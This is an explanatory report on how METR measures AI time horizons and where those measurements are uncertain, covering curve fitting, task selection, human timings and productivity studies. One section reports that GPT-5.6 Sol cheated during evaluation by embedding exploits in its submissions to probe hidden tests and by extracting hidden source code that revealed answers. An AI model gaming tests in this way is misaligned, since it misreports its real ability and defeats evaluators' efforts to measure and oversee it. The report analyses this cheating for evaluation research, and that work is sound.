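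The same proportional increase in human working time can also add different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

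### Running out of long tasks

Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, and METR concluded in its progress report for February 2026 that it needed much longer ones. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already enlarged the collection, but people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. Only 5 of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more, and none lasts longer than 30.

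Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached this limit in spring 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model succeeds at most of the available tasks, there is little data near the point where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends on the assumed curve.

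In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that shows how sensitive its estimates had become to the fitting procedure. The procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut recent estimates by up to 20%, with the one for Opus 4.6 falling from about 14.5 hours to 12.

The choice of tasks affects the horizon more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out reduces the horizon of Opus 4.6 by another 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while other models' horizons typically change by only 5–10%. Most of the drop for Opus 4.6 comes from a few machine learning tasks rated at eight hours each, including one that it always completed and Opus 4.5 never had. The successes may reflect real ability, since Anthropic told METR that it had not trained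 on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is good at similar optimisation problems.

Small groups of tasks also make the measure easier to inflate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original data contained just 14 samples in the range from one to four hours, and that METR had made their topics public. A developer who trained a model on those topics could raise its horizon, perhaps without intending to.

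The human times are uncertain too. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks rated longest are probably shorter than their ratings, for the same reason that the best of 100 translation systems probably has a lucky score. One rough correction for this would reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

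Using only successful attempts has the opposite effect, since people who found a task too hard are left out of the estimate of its length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. It is therefore unclear whether the published figures are too high or too low.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR chose tasks that are easy for AI, all the models' horizons would be too long, but the rate of growth would change little. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look too short and the measured growth too slow.

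Time horizons also grow at different rates on different sets of tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on the researchers' own tasks. They suspected that the difference came from the SWE-bench task times, which were estimates for programmers who already knew the code and may have been too short for the easier problems.

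### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR reported three very different time horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All three come from the same task attempts and differ only in how METR treated cheating.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. This resembles the reward hacking of translation models trained on metrics, except that METR observed it during the test.

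| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cases of cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. On a shallow curve, differences this large on the longest tasks can shift the 50% point substantially.

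METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for measuring whether the model did the work it was asked to do. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so 11.3 hours may understate Sol's ability.

Counting cheating as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Finding the answer in hidden source code takes skill, but it doesn't show that the model could have written the program. The resulting time horizon of more than 270 hours is also far longer than any task in the collection.

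Discarding the attempts is neutral only if Sol would have done about as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheated mainly on tasks that were hard to do honestly. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

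METR believes prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. If so, the time horizon depends partly on how clearly the testers forbid shortcuts, which has little to do with the length of the tasks the model can complete.

### Test tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results that a program can check. Most paid work is less clearly defined and harder to check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample.

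Kwa and colleagues had tested part of the first objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. This is some evidence that the trend extends to messier work. However, a program could score even the messiest of these tasks, so the comparison doesn't cover work whose quality only a person can judge.

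How long a task takes people depends heavily on how familiar they are with the work. On a small set of real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied to Opus 4.5, its 289-minute time horizon would correspond to 16 to 58 minutes for a maintainer. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

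METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth but very different horizons in other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, though much of the data was less reliable. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### Automatic scoring and human review

Software can pass every automatic test and still be unusable because it is badly organised or ignores a project's conventions. METR found that AI agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that, in a comparison based on SWE-bench, maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests. OpenAI found the opposite error in SWE-bench Verified, where some tests reject correct solutions.

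Such a rejection rate could drastically change a time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, a model that passed 96% of one-minute tasks would succeed on only 48% of them. Its success rate would never reach 50%, so it would have no 50% time horizon. This calculation exaggerates the practical problem, because maintainers also reject some human work, and a rejected change may need only a few minutes of repair.

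A productivity trial measures how long people take with and without AI, which avoids the question of what counts as success. In 2025, METR ran one with experienced software developers working on projects they knew well. The early-2025 models slowed them down by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, although the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them faster. Models at that time already had horizons of about an hour or more, so a long horizon did not guarantee that AI would save experts time on familiar code.

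METR published a follow-up in February 2026. The new estimates suggested that AI sped developers up, but METR considered them unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. These developers stayed out of the study or held back tasks they wanted AI to help with. A trial that loses such tasks will probably underestimate the benefit of AI.

In November 2026, METR reported on AI-assisted research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and the 2025 trial gives good reason to doubt developers' impressions of their own speed. METR also found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index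 had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, which is a large acceleration but far less than twelvefold.

### Success rates inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents on its researchers' actual tasks.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

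By October, agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. At these success rates, the length of task they could handle had therefore more than doubled in seven months. These rates are averages, and success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models.

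In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches a much less favourable conclusion from company data. He calculates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons predicted from Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

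Part of this gap exists because experts work faster than newcomers. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, and Naam cites an estimate that specialists can be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of about three of the 33-fold gap unexplained. Some of the rest may arise because the horizons were predicted from an index instead of measured, and because researchers hand over harder work as the models improve. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that an 80% horizon of several hours doesn't mean an agent can be left alone with several hours of an expert's work.

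### The November 2026 tasks

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The longer tasks address the shortage that had made Mythos Preview hard to measure. But timing several people on a week-long task is expensive, and some of the new task lengths are estimates, so human times remain uncertain.

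Models did much worse where the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and whether the test designs were useful was judged by the standards of METR's staff.

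A plausible reason for the difference is that METR's original tasks sampled the kind of work on which reinforcement learning is most effective. Developers use this method to train models on problems that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics, and a program could also check METR's original tasks. A model's horizon on such tasks can double several times without showing how much better the model has become at choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was right.
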